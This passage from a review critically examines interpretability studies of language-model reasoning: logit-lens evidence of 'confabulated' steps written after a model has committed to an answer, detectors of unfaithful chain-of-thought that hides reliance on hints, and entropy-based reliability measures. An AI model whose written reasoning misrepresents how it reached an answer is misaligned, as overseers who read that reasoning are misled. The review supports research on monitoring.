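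Leaving Gemma out lowers the overall share only to 56.5%, but the problem isn't limited to Gemma. Across all models, about 85% of confabulated steps came from responses without such an early commitment. On MMLU-Pro, the text tended to contain the right answer before the lens showed it, perhaps because a response that discusses every option mentions the right one early. Li and colleagues examined 1,704 confabulated steps in which the answer never changed and had an average probability of 85%, but these are less than 2% of the total. The 58.0% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often models keep writing after committing to an answer.

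The readings may also track the next word rather than an answer the model already has, since the researchers don't describe prompting it for the answer at the end of each step. In one response, Qwen2.5-14B derived a minimum value of 16 while the lens gave "16" a probability of zero. The probability rose to one at the next step, where the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16." Li and colleagues acknowledge that on such problems the lens may capture the answer token more than the model's knowledge of the solution.

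Changing the text gives better evidence. In 1,733 responses, replacing a confabulated step with text of the same length from another response lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for replacing a neighbouring or random step. So confabulated steps seem to matter less than others, although no single step mattered much.

They also cut responses short and asked for the answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher when they cut at a confabulated step than at a random step. But they always chose the confabulated step where the right answer was most probable, so we'd expect the model to answer well from there, whether or not the later text was empty. On MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, which need more calculation, cutting at the chosen step was no better than cutting at a neighbouring one.

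### How independent are the lens checks?

To validate the logit lens, Li and colleagues compared it with Patchscopes on 8,864 steps from three models. The two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps at middle layers and 74.7% at final layers. When they disagreed at middle layers, only Patchscopes found the answer. The researchers conclude that the logit lens is conservative.

But a lens that never found the answer would get the same figures at middle layers. Out of 1,000 steps, Patchscopes would find the answer on 244 and the lens on none, so they would agree on the other 756. The researchers don't report how often both methods found the answer, which would settle whether the lens ever found it. That number may be small, because in Llama 3.1 8B, for most of the tests, over 80% of the rise in the answer's probability came in the last 13% of layers.

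Patchscopes is still the more independent of the two lens checks because it reads the state with the model's own layers, though those layers may compute the answer themselves. If Patchscopes is right, the logit lens often detects commitment too late. Correcting this could raise or lower the 61.9%, because agreement would fall on steps where the text hasn't reached the answer yet and rise on steps where it has. The researchers' claim that their scores are lower bounds therefore doesn't follow.

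The second check compared the logit lens with a tuned lens, and the two agreed at least 99.2% of the time on four combinations of model and benchmark. This is weak support for the readings. Both lenses start from the same hidden state and end with the same unembedding, so they share many possible errors. The tuned lens also had very little training. For Qwen2.5-7B, each layer's map has about 12.8 million parameters, and the researchers trained it on 30 examples, while Belrose and colleagues used about 65 million tokens. If the maps started as the identity, as they did in Belrose and colleagues' work, the tuned lens may have stayed close to the logit lens. The agreement figure also counts steps on which neither lens found the answer.

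A third check changes the hidden state $h$ at the last position. With $\hat d$ for the direction of the answer token in the unembedding, scaled to length one, the researchers replaced $h$ with

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$$

They tried values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 10 and reported the one with the largest effect on the answer's probability. Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the answer's component, and setting $\alpha=10$ reverses it and makes it nine times as large. In the strongest result, the 32B DeepSeek model's answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 11 of 20 ProsQA problems. At high values of $\alpha$, some outputs became repeated fragments of the answer word. These results show that the direction affects whether the model can write the answer, which is expected because the model uses that direction to score the answer. They don't show that the model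 had chosen the answer several steps earlier.

### Detecting unfaithful reasoning

Written reasoning is unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer, for example by hiding that the model relied on a hint. To detect this, *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the Jacobian lens in both directions at once. It divides each response into five stages and averages each layer's hidden states within each stage.

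For each combination of layer and stage, they found the words whose lens directions best matched the average difference between faithful and unfaithful responses. In Qwen3-4B, these included "text", "provided" and "assess". A linear classifier then took as input how strongly a new response's states aligned with the chosen words, and how that alignment changed through the layers and through the text.

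Across five datasets, the classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful responses) was 0.75 with Qwen3-4B and 0.74 with Llama-3.1-8B. The best rival methods, which included output measures and hidden-state probes, reached 0.66 and 0.64. Part of the gain over the probes may come from a difference in training. The researchers gave both classes equal weight when training their own classifier but not when training the probes, and in one dataset 87.5% of the responses are unfaithful.

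The lens classifier's advantage is smaller when measured by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a classifier's decision threshold. For Llama, its AUROC was 0.002 to 0.022 higher than the best rival's on each dataset. For Qwen3-4B, the difference ranged from −0.015 to 0.096.

A more basic problem is that most of the hidden states don't come from the model that wrote the reasoning. Wang and colleagues took texts written by several models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and fed them to Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the lens mostly shows how one model processes another's writing. It can pick up signs of unfaithfulness in the text, but not computation that the original model didn't write down. In one dataset, every response follows a misleading hint and counts as faithful if it admits this, so the text alone is enough to classify it.

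The researchers also didn't try the logit lens, so it isn't clear that the Jacobian lens was necessary. Fine detail about depth seems to matter little, since merging all the layers into seven groups lowered balanced accuracy only from 0.695 to 0.693.

### Entropy along the text

Other researchers track uncertainty from one reasoning step to the next without looking at earlier layers. In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Zhao (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solve 300 school maths problems from GSM8K. After each step, Zhao sampled five ways of finishing the solution and computed the entropy of the five final answers. The model was right on 68.8% of problems where this entropy never rose by more than a tiny amount, and on 46.8% of the rest. The total fall in entropy did not predict correctness (rank correlation −0.06).

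The pattern held for Mistral-7B-Instruct on GSM8K (72.3% against 37.6%) and on 500 harder problems from MATH (63.7% against 30.4%).

Easy questions may explain part of the contrast. If all five answers agree after every step, the entropy stays at zero, so it never rises and its total fall is zero. On a hard question, the five answers might go from all different (2.32 bits) to a four-to-one split (0.72), then a three-to-two split (0.97), and finally full agreement (0). The total fall is as large as it can be, even though the entropy rose once.

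Zhao found that the effect remained after controlling for length and for agreement among three separate solutions. But ranking responses from shortest to longest picked out reliable answers about as well overall, and it takes no extra sampling.

Entropy can fall because a model is becoming surer of a wrong answer. If the probabilities of two possible answers go from 60% and 40% to 90% and 10%, the entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.47 bits whichever answer is right. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, state the condition under which entropy tracks correctness. Write $p_k$ for the probability of the right answer after step $k$, and $H_k$ for the entropy of the answer. Then

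$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}}\;\middle|\;H_k<H_{k-1}\right]>0$$

In words, the steps that make the model more certain must, on average, make the right answer more likely.

They didn't test this condition directly. Instead, they checked in sixteen models whether entropy and the negative log-probability of the right answer fell together within each response. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the average correlation was −0.32 before instruction tuning and 0.76 after it. On MATH, it rose from −0.39 to 0.49. They argue that training on correct solutions connects the two quantities, and that the connection weakens when problems are too hard for the model.

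Some results don't fit this account well. The base version of Qwen2.5-14B already had a correlation of 0.78 on GSM8K. On MATH, the lowest correlation of all (−0.77) came from a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for reasoning. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues treat all unreadable answers as one answer, so responses cut off by the length limit might have caused this negative correlation. The correlation may also partly measure accuracy, because in the two-answer example its sign depends only on which answer is right.

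A simpler measure averages the entropy of the next-token predictions over the whole response. In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 20 responses per MATH-500 problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and this average separated wrong from right responses with an AUROC of 0.746. Using jumps in entropy to choose where to restart the reasoning raised accuracy to 77.6%, compared with 72.6% for a similar method that restarts at random points and 70.2% for DoLa, which uses earlier layers. But DoLa doesn't regenerate text repeatedly, so its lower accuracy doesn't show that outputs are a better guide than layers.

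### Do the layers add anything?

Srey and colleagues found that adding information from earlier layers to output measures improved results for ordinary answers. None of the studies of written reasoning reports testing this combination, though two of them compare one kind of measure with the other.

In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen and colleagues measured the share of tokens that settle late, meaning that their logit-lens distribution comes close to the output only in the last 15% of layers. Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, this share had an average correlation of 0.69 with accuracy, compared with 0.57 for low output entropy and 0.61 for the best output measure. It beat output entropy in 20 of the 32 combinations. Each correlation rests on only five points, because the researchers sorted the responses into five groups, and a correlation over five points has to exceed about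 0.88 to be statistically significant.

Late settling is also very common in reasoning text. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that late settling flags too many tokens to be informative by itself. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) found that most tokens settled late in most of the six models it studied, and that the lens's entropy collapsed in the middle layers, before the top token settled. So the top token can still change after a middle layer shows low entropy. This complicates *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026), which treats the fall in entropy as the point where a model becomes confident and finds that this point comes later in stronger reasoners.

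Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, compared how hidden states change along the text with how they change across layers, without using a lens. They averaged the hidden states over blocks of 500 tokens in three reasoning models of about 14 billion parameters. Measures of change along the text predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74. The AUROCs were 0.58 and 0.67 for change across layers, and 0.44 to 0.59 for output measures. However, the output measures came from a single prediction at the start of the final answer. Ding and colleagues' result suggests that entropy over the whole response could do much better, although they used a different model and benchmark.

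Response length may also explain some of the advantage of the measures along the text. One of them averages the cosine similarity between each block-to-block change and the overall change from start to end. If the changes between $N$ blocks are equal in size and at right angles to each other, as in an idealized random drift, this average is $1/\sqrt{N-1}$, which is 0.5 for 5 blocks and 0.25 for 17. The other two measures also depend on the number of blocks. Longer responses were usually less accurate in Chen and colleagues' tests, so these measures could predict errors partly by detecting long responses.
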